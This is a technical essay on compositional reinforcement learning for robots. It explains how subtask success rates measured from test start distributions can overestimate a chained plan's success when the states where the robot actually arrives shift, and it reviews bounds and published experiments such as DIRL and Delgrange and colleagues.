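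This shows that σ varies, but not how low it goes. Tian and colleagues prove that t tosses of each coin suffice, given enough coins, to reconstruct the whole distribution of the coins' probabilities with an error of order 1/t, and that no method can do better. They measure the error by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the reconstruction into the true distribution. An accurate reconstruction can still miss entry states with a total weight of 0.1 percent, because they add at most 0.001 to this error even if the policy always fails from them and the reconstruction assigns them a success probability of 1.

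A tester who records where each rollout began keeps information that the pooled success rate discards. In the room with 100 entry states, about 12 of the 15 failures in 300 rollouts would begin in a corner, and listing failures by starting state would make the problem obvious. With only ten entry states, 300 rollouts would give about 30 per state.

### The chance of missing a bad region

Rollout records cannot show a problem in a region where no rollout began. If a region has probability q under D, n independent draws from D all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

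| Region's probability under D | Chance that 300 draws all miss it | Draws needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.0000002 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 0.049 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.74 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.97 | about 30,000 |

A test with 300 rollouts is very likely to sample a region that makes up 1 percent of the starts, but more likely than not to miss one that makes up 0.1 percent. A miss is more likely over a whole route. If each of five subtasks has a bad region that makes up 1 percent of its starts, the chance of missing at least one of these regions is about 22 percent.

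A bad region can be sampled without producing a failure. If a region is sampled with probability 1 percent and the policy fails from it half the time, the chance that 300 rollouts include no failure from that region is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 0.22.

A failure may also be due to bad luck. On a slippery floor, a policy with σ = 0.99 at every entry state fails about three times in 300 rollouts, and a single failure looks the same whether the robot slipped or began in a state from which it nearly always fails. In the continuous labyrinth, random draws almost never produce the same position and velocity twice, so each sampled state gets one rollout unless the tester returns to it. Ten more rollouts from the same state would usually distinguish the two cases, since a policy with σ = 0.99 there would succeed in nearly all of them and one with σ = 0.20 in about two. These extra rollouts don't help the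 tester find other states where the policy usually fails.

The probabilities in the table are for draws from D. A region that accounts for 0.1 percent of those draws may account for a much larger share of the robot's actual arrivals.

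## How far can an average mislead about the whole task?

The probability that a chain of subtasks succeeds is exactly the product of the subtasks' average success rates, where each average is taken over the states in which the robot actually begins that subtask. When designers fill in the high-level model from tests, they instead use averages over the states the tester drew. If the tests are long enough to remove sampling noise, this substitution is the only source of error in the prediction.

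### The chain identity

Suppose a plan runs k subtasks in a fixed order. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of each subtask's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did.

Consider the factor for subtask i. Given that the earlier subtasks all succeeded, the robot begins subtask i in an entry state s with probability ν_i(s), where ν_i is the arrival distribution. By the Markov property, its chance of success from there is σ_i(s), whatever happened before. The factor is therefore the mean of σ_i under ν_i. Writing m_i(ν_i) for this mean,

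m_i(ν_i) = Σ ν_i(s) σ_i(s),

and the chain identity is

P(all k subtasks succeed) = m₁(ν₁) × m₂(ν₂) × … × m_k(ν_k).

A high-level model that takes its numbers from tests predicts

m₁(D₁) × m₂(D₂) × … × m_k(D_k)

instead, where D_i is the start distribution in the test of subtask i. The soundness gap is the second product minus the first. If the meta-policy chooses subtasks at random, the identity holds for each possible path, with arrival distributions that belong to that path, and the total is a weighted sum over paths.

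### Bounds for one subtask

Counting failures helps show how large the gap can be. Let φ(s) = 1 − σ(s) be the probability of failure from entry state s, and let ε = Σ D(s) φ(s) be the average failure rate in the test.

If nothing links ν to D, the best available bound is m(ν) ≥ σ_min, because the robot may always arrive in the worst state. Suppose n entry states are equally likely in testing, and a policy always succeeds from all but one of them and always fails from that one. Its test average is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows, but its success rate in the running system may be zero.

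A high average does limit how much of D can be bad. Let B be the set of entry states from which the policy fails with probability at least t. These states alone contribute at least t × D(B) to ε, so

D(B) ≤ ε / t.

This is Markov's inequality. In the room with 100 entry states, ε is 0.0495, so states with a failure probability of 0.8 or more can make up at most 0.0495/0.8, or about 6.2 percent, of the test's starts. The corners are such states, and they make up 5 percent. But the inequality never rules out a small set of states from which the policy always fails. To rule out such a set, a tester would need other information, such as a tail average, which covers only the worst few percent of starts.

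A useful bound on the running system needs some limit on how much ν can differ from D. One such limit is the coverage factor C, the largest value of ν(s)/D(s) over the entry states. Multiplying and dividing by D(s) gives

Σ ν(s) φ(s) = Σ [ν(s)/D(s)] D(s) φ(s) ≤ C Σ D(s) φ(s) = Cε.

The failure rate in the running system is at most C times the failure rate in the test. C equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and exceeds 1 otherwise. If the robot can reach a state that the tester never draws, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

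Another way to compare the distributions is the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σ |ν(s) − D(s)|,

which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that ν and D give to any one set of states. Delgrange and colleagues use it to compare a room's true transitions with those of a simplified model. Here it bounds the difference between the two means. To prove this, write

m(D) − m(ν) = Σ [D(s) − ν(s)] σ(s)

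and split the sum into the states where D is larger and the states where ν is larger. Because both distributions add up to 1, the differences D(s) − ν(s) add up to d over the first group and to −d over the second. The success function is at most σ_max, its largest value, in the first group and at least σ_min in the second. So

m(D) − m(ν) ≤ d (σ_max − σ_min) ≤ d.

Swapping the two distributions proves the same limit for m(ν) − m(D).

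The coverage bound is usually better for a well-trained policy, because it shrinks in proportion to ε. If a policy fails in 0.1 percent of test runs, C is 6 and d is 0.25, the coverage bound limits failure in the running system to 0.6 percent, while the total variation bound allows 25.1 percent. The total variation bound is better when the tester overlooked a few states. Suppose 99 percent of arrivals follow D exactly and the other 1 percent fall in states that the tester never draws. Then C is infinite, but d is 0.01. A designer can also combine the two bounds. If the ratio is at most C except on states that receive a fraction δ of the arrivals, the failure rate is at most Cε + δ.

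### One room, then three

In the room with 100 entry states, the policy succeeds with probability 0.99 from 95 states and 0.20 from the 5 in the corner. The tester gives every state a probability of 0.01. Now suppose that 30 percent of the robot's arrivals are in the corner, spread evenly over its five states, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 95. The true success rate is

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.753,

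compared with 0.9505 in the test.

Each corner state has an arrival probability of 0.06, six times its probability in the test. For the other states the ratio is about 0.74, so the largest ratio, C, is 6. The coverage bound allows a failure rate of up to 6 × 0.0495 = 0.297, and the true rate is 0.247. The bound is higher than the true rate because it multiplies all failures by six, including those from the 95 good states, which the robot reaches less often than the tester started it there.

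The total variation distance is ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so success is at least 0.9505 − 0.25 = 0.7005. If the range of σ is known to be 0.79, the maximum possible loss falls to 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.1975, which equals the true difference, but anyone who knows this range already knows σ_min.

For a longer chain, a union bound extends the result: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A chain that fails has a first failure. The probability that the first failure comes at subtask i is the probability of getting that far, which is at most 1, times the failure rate under ν_i, which is at most C_i ε_i. Adding these up gives

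P(the chain fails) ≤ C₁ε₁ + C₂ε₂ + … + C_kε_k.

He and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for language models that solve a problem in several steps. When no C_iε_i exceeds 1, the chain identity gives a slightly stronger result, that the probability of success is at least the product of the factors 1 − C_iε_i.

A designer can work backward from the sum to set a failure limit for each test. With five subtasks, a coverage factor of 6 for each and an allowed failure rate of 5 percent for the whole task, each subtask may fail in at most 0.05/30, or about 0.17 percent, of test runs. If arrivals matched the tests, the limit would be 1 percent.

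Now suppose the robot has to cross three rooms like the one above. In each room, 30 percent of the runs that crossed all the earlier rooms arrive in the corner.

| | One room | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model, using the test average | 0.9505 | 0.859 |
| True success | 0.753 | 0.427 |
| Coverage bound | at least 0.703 | at least 0.347 |
| Total variation bound | at least 0.7005 | at least 0.344 |
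| Uniform bound, using σ_min | at least 0.20 | at least 0.008 |

The soundness gap for three rooms is 0.432. The model predicts that the robot will usually succeed, but the robot usually fails. The uniform bound is sound but too low for any planner to use. The coverage and total variation entries for three rooms multiply the one-room bounds. The union bound is looser here, at only 1 − 3 × 0.297 = 0.109, although the product and the union bound are nearly equal when failure rates are small.

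Each additional room multiplies the ratio of predicted to true success by 0.9505/0.753, or about 1.26. After ten rooms, the model predicts a success rate of 0.60 and the true rate is 0.06.

### The mismatch coefficient in reinforcement learning theory

The coverage factor is related to a ratio that theorists have used for over two decades. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, started from the problem that the usual training objective gives little weight to unlikely states, even when the agent needs to improve there to do well. In a two-state example, ordinary gradient learning reduced the time the agent spent in one state from a fifth to about one ten-millionth, and learning stalled for a long period.

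Their remedy was to let the agent restart from a more even distribution μ. Suppose that, averaged over the states the agent visits after such restarts, the best available changes of action would gain less than ε. Kakade and Langford prove that the policy's value under the original start distribution is then within

ε / (1 − γ)² × (largest ratio)

of the best possible, where γ is the discount factor and the ratio compares how often an optimal policy visits a state with that state's probability under μ. The key step in the proof is the one in the coverage bound, which trades an average under one distribution for an average under another at the price of the largest ratio between them.

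This ratio is the mismatch coefficient in the training-time bounds of Agarwal and colleagues. They distinguish it from the concentrability coefficient, which is at least as large because it takes the largest ratio over all policies the agent might follow. The coverage factor C differs from both because it compares arrivals with test starts only at the handover, and for the policies in use rather than an optimal one. C therefore appears in the bound without a discount factor.

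A designer who wants to keep a subtask's test result while replacing the policy before it needs something closer to concentrability, a ratio that holds for every possible arrival distribution. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the mismatch is at most the number of states when sampling is uniform, so C is at most 100 in the room with 100 entry states. With ε = 0.0495, the bound on the failure probability is then 4.95, which is of little help because it exceeds 1. For this bound to guarantee success with probability 0.95 from every entry state, the test average would have to reach 0.9995.

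In a continuous entry set there is no such ceiling, and C can be huge for harmless reasons. For the rolling ball, suppose the tester draws each of the four coordinates evenly from its range. If the preceding policy always delivers the ball within the same tenth of each range, and spreads it evenly there, C is 10⁴. The success rate from that small region may be excellent, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it must hold even if all the test's failures fall there.

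*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), which studies learning from a fixed set of past data, calls a bound on concentrability a strong assumption that is hard to verify because there are so many possible policies and resulting distributions. Verifying the bound is easier for a particular chain, since a designer can run it and see where the robot arrives. The largest ratio is still difficult to estimate, because it may occur at a state that appears in few of the records.

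Delgrange and colleagues also use a ratio of entry probabilities to extend their training guarantees to the running system, but they raise it to the power of the number of states. With 100 states, even a ratio of 1.1 would become about 14,000. Their bound concerns errors in a simplified model of each room, averaged over the states the agent visits in the long run, and a change in the entry probabilities can alter how often it visits each of them. The bound on Σ ν(s) φ(s) needs only the first power of the ratio because σ(s) already accounts for everything that happens after the robot enters the room at s.

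### Measured gaps

*SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap on a real robot arm with a jointed hand. Its policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not from rewards, but the chain identity still applies. The robot had three tasks: turning a cube in its hand, unscrewing a nut and putting it in a container, and opening a kettle. The researchers tested each subtask's policy separately in 20 runs, multiplied the success rates, and compared the product with the success rate over 20 runs of the whole task.

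In the nut task, the robot reached the nut in 85 percent of the separate tests, unscrewed it in 75 percent and placed it in the container in 30 percent. The product of these rates is 19 percent. When the robot ran the three policies in sequence, it failed all 20 times, which would happen only about 1.5 percent of the time if the true success rate were 19 percent. Over all three tasks, the products averaged 30 percent, or about 18 successes in 60 runs, but the robot succeeded 3 times.

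Tamura and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the handovers between subtasks. Small errors build up during a subtask, so the robot finishes in a position unlike those where the human demonstrations of the next subtask began. They changed only how each subtask ends. Near the end, the robot samples several candidate movements from its current policy and carries out the one whose predicted endpoint is closest to the starting positions in the next subtask's demonstrations. With this change, the robot succeeded in 16 of 60 runs.

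Steering does not change the next policy, so the policy's success function σ stays the same for a given starting position. Steering mainly changes ν. The experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence that a shift in arrivals caused most of the gap. The separate success rates each come from 20 runs, so they are too rough to support finer conclusions about single subtasks.

The grid-world results of Delgrange and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their high-level model overestimated the discounted value in all five settings they report. In a building with nine rooms where the agent had three lives, the model predicted 0.434 and the measured value was 0.010, yet the agent reached its target in 70 percent of those runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two measured figures imply that successful runs took more than 400 steps on average, far longer than is consistent with the model's prediction.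 The simplified room models also had sizeable errors, so we cannot tell from these numbers how much of the discrepancy came from changed arrivals.

### Why arrivals can shift towards bad states

Several features of compositional training make overestimates more likely, so the errors may not average out as they might if arrivals differed from test starts only by chance.

The first is the reward. Neary and colleagues reward every exit state equally in the grid labyrinth, so training does not favor those from which the next policy does well. Discounting rewards, as is common, favors whichever exit state the policy can reach soonest.

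Suppose that learning the shortcut along the wall into the room with 100 entry states raises the previous policy's success probability from 0.95 to 0.97, but also raises the share of arrivals in the corner from 5 to 30 percent. The high-level model's predicted success rate for both subtasks together rises from 0.95 × 0.9505 = 0.903 to 0.97 × 0.9505 = 0.922. The true success rate falls from 0.903 to 0.97 × 0.753 = 0.730, even though every number the designer monitors has improved or stayed the same.

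The planner also adds bias because it chooses the route with the highest predicted success, which tends to favor routes whose subtasks the tests overestimate. Suppose that several routes all have a true success rate of 0.8, and that each prediction is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. The predictions are correct on average. But with two routes, at least one prediction will be 0.9 three times out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen route is 0.85. With ten routes, the chosen route's prediction is 0.9 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

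When the true rates differ, the planner may also choose the worse route. For example, it picks a route with a predicted success rate of 85 percent and a true rate of 75 percent over one whose predicted and true rates are both 80 percent.

Sampling noise also causes this bias, but more rollouts reduce only the part due to noise. True lower bounds on σ avoid the problem because every route's prediction is then at most its true success rate, including that of the route with the highest prediction.

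The training schedule of Neary and colleagues can make this worse because it gives priority to the subtask with the largest apparent shortfall. A subtask that the tests overestimate is therefore less likely to be trained next, while underestimated subtasks get extra training or drop out of the plan.

Reuse in new tasks is another cause, because the old test average stays in the model while ν changes. Each new task also gives the planner another set of routes to choose from, some with overestimated subtasks.

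### When the average is too low

The gap can also go the other way. If D gives some weight to every state in which the robot arrives, then

m(ν) − m(D) = Cov(ν/D, σ),

where Cov is the covariance under D, a measure of how far two quantities tend to be high in the same states. The test average understates success when the robot arrives especially often in states from which the policy does well. If the robot always enters the three rooms through the middle of the doorway and never lands in a corner, it crosses all three with probability 0.99³ = 0.970, and the model's 0.859 is a safe underestimate.

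Earlier subtasks can produce such a match by filtering out some of the difficult runs. Suppose the robot begins a hall on the left or the right with equal probability and stays on that side throughout. The hall policy and the kitchen policy that follows it each succeed with probability 1 on the left and 0.6 on the right. Tests that weight the two sides equally give each policy an average of 0.8, so the model predicts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for both subtasks together. But a run that gets through the hall is on the left with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The kitchen policy's success rate under ν is therefore 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.85, and the true rate for both subtasks is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68.

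If the hall policy instead makes the robot change sides on the way, the successful runs arrive mostly on the right, where the kitchen policy is weaker. The kitchen policy's success rate under ν drops to 0.75, and the true success rate for the whole task drops to 0.60, below the prediction. Testing the subtasks separately gives the same results in both cases.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel along a route. For example, a route might cross two copies of the room with 100 entry states, where the robot never arrives in the corner of the first but arrives in the corner of the second 9.8 percent of the time. It then crosses both with probability 0.99 × 0.913 ≈ 0.903. The model predicts 0.9505² ≈ 0.903, although 0.9505 is too low for the first room and too high for the second.

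## Is an average enough if it is taken over the states where the subtask really begins?

By the chain identity, the success rate of a fixed plan depends only on how each subtask performs from the states in which the robot arrives. A policy that fails from the corner of a room does not lower this rate if the robot never arrives there. One way to address the soundness gap is therefore to keep the average but train and test each subtask from its arrival distribution ν instead of a convenient start distribution D. The coverage factor is then 1, and the predicted success rate differs from the true one only by sampling error.

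Testing also becomes easier, because pooled rollouts can estimate this average but not σ_min. However, ν depends on the policies and the route that bring the robot to the subtask, so a designer cannot determine ν by studying the subtask alone.

### Training from the predecessors' arrivals

DIRL (Jothimurugan et al., 2021) is an early version of this approach. The user writes the task as a logical specification, for example "reach the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, and avoid the obstacle". DIRL converts the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without breaking a safety condition. Because the graph comes from the specification alone, it may contain a subtask that no policy can complete, such as one between two rooms with a wall in the way.

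The cost of an edge e is

c(e) = −log P(e),

where P(e) is the probability that the edge's policy succeeds from a start state drawn from a given distribution over the region. The logarithm turns products into sums. Two edges with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 cost 0.105 and 0.223, and exp(−0.328) is 0.72, the product of the two rates. The cheapest path is therefore the one with the highest product.

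Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding cheapest paths, works outward from the start and always settles the nearest remaining vertex next. DIRL combines this search with training:

1. It picks the unsettled region with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. It runs the policies along that path and records the states in which they enter the region.
3. It trains a policy for each edge that leaves the region, beginning every episode in a state from this distribution, and estimates the policy's success rate.
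4. It repeats these steps until it settles a region that completes the task.

Step 2 counts only the runs that completed all the earlier edges, so the recorded distribution is ν for that path. Training must then start from these states repeatedly. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume a simulator that can restart from any state it has already visited. If there isn't one, they suggest running the earlier policies from the beginning for each episode and trying again whenever they fail. If those policies succeed half the time, half of the attempts produce no training episode.

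DIRL comes with a lower bound on the success of the whole task. If ρ is the path that the search returns and c(ρ) is the sum of its edge costs, then

P(the run satisfies the specification) ≥ exp(−c(ρ)).

The right side is the product of the success rates under the arrival distributions. The proof cuts each run at the first moment it reaches the next region and multiplies the conditional probabilities, as in the chain identity. The result is an inequality because a run may also satisfy the specification in a way the product does not count, such as by straying into the other permitted room. The theorem places no condition on the worst entry state. If a policy always fails from 1 percent of its arrivals, that only lowers its factor in the product by 0.01.

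The theorem is stated for exact costs, while the algorithm estimates them from rollouts. Here, however, more rollouts do remove the error, because the tester draws starting states from the distribution of states where the subtask really begins.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DIRL in a building with 16 rooms, using five specifications of increasing length. The shortest was to reach either of two rooms. The longest had four segments, in each of which the agent had to reach the diagonally opposite room through one of the other two corners. Each edge policy was a network with two layers of 30 neurons, trained for between 6,000 and 72,000 episodes. Over ten runs, DIRL learned good policies for all five specifications, while none of the competing methods succeeded on specifications with more than one segment. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. Results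 were similar for a simulated robot arm that had to approach, grasp, lift and place a block.

One competitor was the averaging planner from the group's 2020 work on abstract value iteration. It retrains every edge policy several times as the start distributions change, whereas DIRL trains each policy at most once. That comparison comes closest to testing the choice of start distribution, since most of the other methods do not divide the task into separately trained subtasks. The experiments are weaker evidence about prediction, because they report the success of the finished controllers but do not compare it with exp(−c(ρ)).

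### An estimate that belongs to one path

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path only if the edge weights are fixed. In DIRL, an edge's weight depends on how the robot reached the region where the edge begins, so Jothimurugan and colleagues describe their search order as a heuristic.

The room with 100 entry states shows how the search can go wrong. Suppose the robot can reach its door in two ways. A route along the wall succeeds with probability 0.97 but brings the robot into the corner 30 percent of the time. A route through the middle succeeds with probability 0.95 and never ends in the corner. DIRL chooses the wall route because it has the higher success probability, then trains the next policy on the entry states that route produces. Suppose this training raises the success probability in the corner from 0.20 to 0.60, while the probability elsewhere is 0.99. The next policy then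 succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.873, and the two subtasks together succeed with probability 0.97 × 0.873 = 0.847. The route through the middle would have given 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941, but DIRL had already chosen the wall route.

The best plan may also depend on where in the region the robot arrives. A robot in the corner might do better to leave by another door. Jothimurugan and colleagues list this as a limitation of DIRL, which commits to a single path.

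Later changes cause a larger problem. If an engineer retrains the first of five policies, the robot may start each later subtask in different states. The success rates of the other four policies are then out of date, even though those policies have not changed. A change of route has the same effect on every subtask after the point where the new route rejoins the old one. Since each policy trains on the states where the earlier policies leave the robot, a team cannot train the policies along a path in parallel.

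*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) introduces AutoSpec, a framework that can run on top of DIRL and changes the specification when an edge's policy succeeds too rarely. One kind of change shrinks a region by removing the starting states from which sampled runs failed. In the paper's nine-room example, the middle region overlaps a trap from which the agent cannot escape, and the refined region excludes the trap. After each successful change, AutoSpec learns a new set of policies for the entire graph.

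A designer can sometimes still use the old estimates by treating the old arrivals as D and the new ones as ν, then applying the coverage or total variation bound. If the policy failed in 0.5 percent of the old runs and no entry state is now more than twice as likely as before, it fails in at most 1 percent of the new ones. But the designer still has to run the new chain to find out how much the distribution of arrivals has changed.

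If testing a subtask requires running the earlier ones anyway, running the whole plan and counting its successes is enough for one finished route, and it doesn't require the chain identity. Separate estimates for each subtask are more useful during development, when they help the designer compare unfinished routes and find the subtask that needs more training. Unlike the uniform guarantee, however, these estimates do not give each subtask a number that stays valid in plans nobody has run yet.

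### Rooms with fixed entrances

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) try to combine average-case guarantees with reusable policies in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. They assume that the designer knows the map of a building but can learn what happens inside its rooms only from simulators. Their running example is a warehouse robot that delivers a package among moving forklifts and workers.

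Every room has an entrance function, which assigns each door a probability distribution over entry states. The door may fix the robot's position exactly, while the distribution describes where the forklifts are when the robot enters. As in the 2024 version of the work, the analysis assumes that this distribution depends only on the door, not on the route or the earlier policies.

For a robot that has entered room u by door d and is heading for door d′, the high-level model uses the transition probability

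p(d, d′) = Σ I_u(s | d) V(s),

where I_u(s | d) is the entrance function and V(s) is the discounted value of the policy for door d′. A run that leaves by the right door after j steps contributes γ^j to V, and a failed run contributes zero. Without the discount, V(s) would be σ(s), and the formula would be the average success rate with the entrance function as its weights.

Treating discounted values as probabilities works because both multiply along a route. If the robot crosses two rooms in three steps each, each crossing has value γ³, and the product is γ⁶, the correct discount for six steps. So when V and the entrance functions are exact, the model gives the exact discounted value of the real system.

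The assumption about doors lets one arrival distribution per door serve all paths, so the planner can change its route and reuse the same numbers. DIRL, by contrast, needs a new arrival distribution for every path. But the assumption is strong. In the case studies of Delgrange and colleagues, adversaries move from room to room, and the agent's remaining life points carry over. An agent that has crossed six rooms will usually have fewer life points left than one that has crossed two, even if both enter by the same door.

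### Theorem 5 and the shift between training and use

The exact V is unknown, so Delgrange and colleagues train a simplified model of each room together with the policy and calculate the value from that model. Each simplified state stands for many real ones. The transition loss L_P measures the model's error as the total variation distance between the real distribution over next simplified states and the model's, averaged over the states the agent visits in training.

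This average depends on where training begins. In one of their illustrations, training starts the agent at a uniformly random position in a room with an exit on the right. During use, the agent enters from above or below and heads for the same exit, so it may never visit part of the room and may spend far more time in the rest. The training loss can therefore be small even when the error is large in the states the agent now visits. In the 2024 version, Delgrange and colleagues warned that in the worst case the losses in training and in use could be "completely unrelated". The changed entry distribution acts as a disturbance to the room's transition probabilities. Because this disturbance recurs on every entry, how often the agent visits each state in the long run can differ greatly from training.

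Theorem 5 of the 2025 paper limits the damage:

|V_real − V_model| ≤ (L_I + K · L̄_P) / (ξ_reset (1 − γ)).

V_real is the discounted value of the running system, and V_model is the predicted value. L̄_P is the mean of the rooms' training losses, weighted by how often the planner uses each room and exit. The entrance loss L_I is the average total variation distance between the real entrance functions and the model's. ξ_reset is the fraction of time steps at which a run ends and a new one begins, so 1/ξ_reset is the average length of a run.

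The theorem requires state coverage, meaning that any state the agent keeps returning to within a room when the composed system runs must also be one it keeps returning to when training in that room. This corresponds to requiring a finite coverage factor, except that it applies to all the states the agent visits in the room, not only entry states. The constant K accounts for the difference between how often the agent visits these states in training and in use. The 2025 theorem establishes only that some K exists. The explicit formula from 2024 contains the ratio of entry probabilities raised to the power of the number of states.

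If the losses fall to zero, the model's prediction becomes exact, even though a policy may still do badly from some entry states. The theorem therefore supports the view that averages can be enough. But L_I and K both depend on the distribution of states in the composed system, so testing the rooms separately doesn't provide enough information to calculate the bound. In 2024, Delgrange and colleagues learned the entrance functions by running the policies under a planner that chose doors at random, then fitting a neural network to the recorded entries. If the door alone determines the entry distribution, those records also describe entries under the final planner. Otherwise, changing the planner shifts the entry distribution again.

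### The bound and the reported figures

Delgrange and colleagues report one loss for each of four exit directions. The losses are between 0.48 and 0.78 in a grid world with nine rooms, and between 0.32 and 0.48 in a map for the video game Doom, where the agent sees the game's images. The discount factor is 0.99.

With these numbers the bound is uninformative. The two values in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. Dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the losses by 100. The bound is 32 even with the smallest loss, no entrance loss, K = 1 and runs that last a single step. If runs last 100 steps on average, it is 3,200.

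To bring the bound down to 0.1 for runs of 100 steps, the mean loss must be at most 0.00001. The margin of error in the reported losses is 0.01, a thousand times as large. By Hoeffding's inequality, shrinking the margin to 0.00001 would require about 15 billion sampled transitions instead of about 15,000.

The loss estimate adds to the problem. It is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the transitions that occurred. Suppose a forklift turns left or right with equal probability, and the model reproduces this perfectly. The true loss is zero, but the model gave each observed turn a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. The method estimates an upper bound on the loss, as is explicit in the 2024 proof. In a room with random transitions, better training may never bring this estimate near zero.

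The measured results are more informative. For each setting, Delgrange and colleagues report the undiscounted fraction of runs that reached the goal, the discounted value the model predicted, and the discounted value they measured in simulation.

| Setting | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
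| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 adversaries | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In the Doom map, the predictions agree with the measured values to within about the reported margins. They still agree when the number of adversaries rises from 8 to 20, even though Delgrange and colleagues kept the room models and policies unchanged. The drop in the prediction from 0.242 to 0.087 therefore presumably comes from the model's description of how the agent enters rooms. If so, this is the paper's best evidence that a high-level model can predict well by averaging over entrances.

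In the grid world, the predictions are too high. Delgrange and colleagues still describe them as consistent with the observations, because each one lies between the measured discounted value and the fraction of runs that reached the goal. This is a weak test, because the predictions should match the measured discounted value. The fraction of successful runs is only an upper limit, since discounting can only lower a value. With nine rooms and three lives, any prediction from 0.010 to 0.700 would have passed.

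They attribute the better agreement in Doom to its lower losses, which in theory indicate more accurate room models. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the comparison covers only two environments, and the estimated losses also depend on how random each environment is.

The number of lives may be another explanation. According to the 2024 version, the policies trained with a single life, and the count of remaining lives is part of the state. The prediction is 1.8 times the measured value in the only grid setting with one life, and 22 to 43 times the measured value in the next three settings. In the 49-room building, so few runs succeeded that the ratio means little. If the policies or the room models use the life count, an agent that enters a room with three lives is in a state that training never covered, and the condition of Theorem 5 fails. Delgrange and colleagues do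 not test this explanation.

With five lives, the model predicted a discounted value of 0.346 for the 25-room building, which may be too high for any arrival distribution. Suppose the goal is in the room diagonally opposite the start, as in the nine-room building, and the agent moves one cell per step. Since each room is 20 cells wide, the shortest route takes 122 steps, so no controller can have a value above 0.99¹²², or about 0.29. In that case, at least part of the error must come from the learned room models or entrance functions, not from a policy that met harder entry states than expected.

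### Resetting between subtasks

A designer can control ν instead of estimating it. One way is to limit the exit set, as Neary and colleagues did when they required the rolling ball to leave each room slowly. Another is to insert a reset, a short routine that returns the robot or its surroundings to a standard condition before the next subtask begins.

If the reset before each subtask i succeeds with probability r_i and leaves the system in a state drawn from D_i, the distribution used in the tests, then the success rate of the whole chain is the product of the terms r_i × m_i(D_i), whatever the earlier policies did. In the three-room example where 30 percent of arrivals are in the corner, the success rate predicted from the test averages was 0.859, but the true rate was 0.427. If each room is preceded by a reset that works 98 percent of the time and places the robot in an entry state chosen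 uniformly at random, the true rate rises to (0.98 × 0.9505)³ = 0.808.

Resetting to a single good state raises the success rate further, to (0.98 × 0.99)³ = 0.913. The average and the worst case are then the same, because an entry set with one state has only one value of σ. Three hundred rollouts from that state are therefore direct evidence about σ_min. A real robot returns only approximately to the same state, so some variation remains, but over a much smaller set.

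The difficulty moves to the reset, which has to work from wherever the previous subtask ends. This is usually easy for a robot arm that only has to return to a fixed pose. *ConceptTree* (2026) describes a system for tasks such as making coffee, in which a script moves the arm to a standard pose after every skill. The script is meant to keep the arm out of the camera's view. It also makes the arm's starting position predictable, but the cups stay wherever the previous skill left them.

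*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this omission can matter in simulated chains of three kitchen skills, using policies that had learned each skill separately from demonstrations. Between skills, the simulator returned the arm to its home position and left everything else as it was. The skills succeeded 79 percent of the time on average when tested alone. In the chains, 88.5 percent of runs completed the first skill, 34.3 percent the first two, and 7.6 percent all three. Wagh and colleagues selected these ten chains, the worst in the benchmark, because at most 30 percent of runs completed them, so the figures show how bad the problem can get, not how bad it usually is.

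To find the cause, they waited until a skill stalled and then restored different parts of the scene to their standard condition:

| What the simulator restored | Runs that completed all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 percent |
| Arm only | 13.2 percent |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2 percent |
| Arm and secondary objects | 26.8 percent |
| Full scene | 51.8 percent |

Restoring the arm made little difference. The important changes were to drawers that an earlier skill had left open and to objects that the next skill did not use. The object it did use was typically within a centimetre of its usual place. With the full scene restored, the success rate was close to 0.79³ = 0.49, the rate expected if each skill started as it did in its own test. The match is only rough because the three-skill chains do not use all the skills equally and the restoration also gives a stalled skill another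 try.

Retrying alone does not explain the improvement. Wagh and colleagues sampled eight attempts and kept the best. This raised success from 35 to 100 percent when the attempts began from ordinary starting states, but produced no successes from the states where skills had stalled. The failures were therefore not bad luck, because the success function must be close to zero at the stalled states they tested.

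A simulator can put a drawer back instantly, but a real robot has to close it. Wagh and colleagues trained a policy to restore the scene using only camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings. The full system, which added a detector for stalled skills and some further training of the skills, completed the chain in 26.5 percent of runs, about half the rate with perfect restoration. Returning the arm home and retrying completed it in 12.9 percent.

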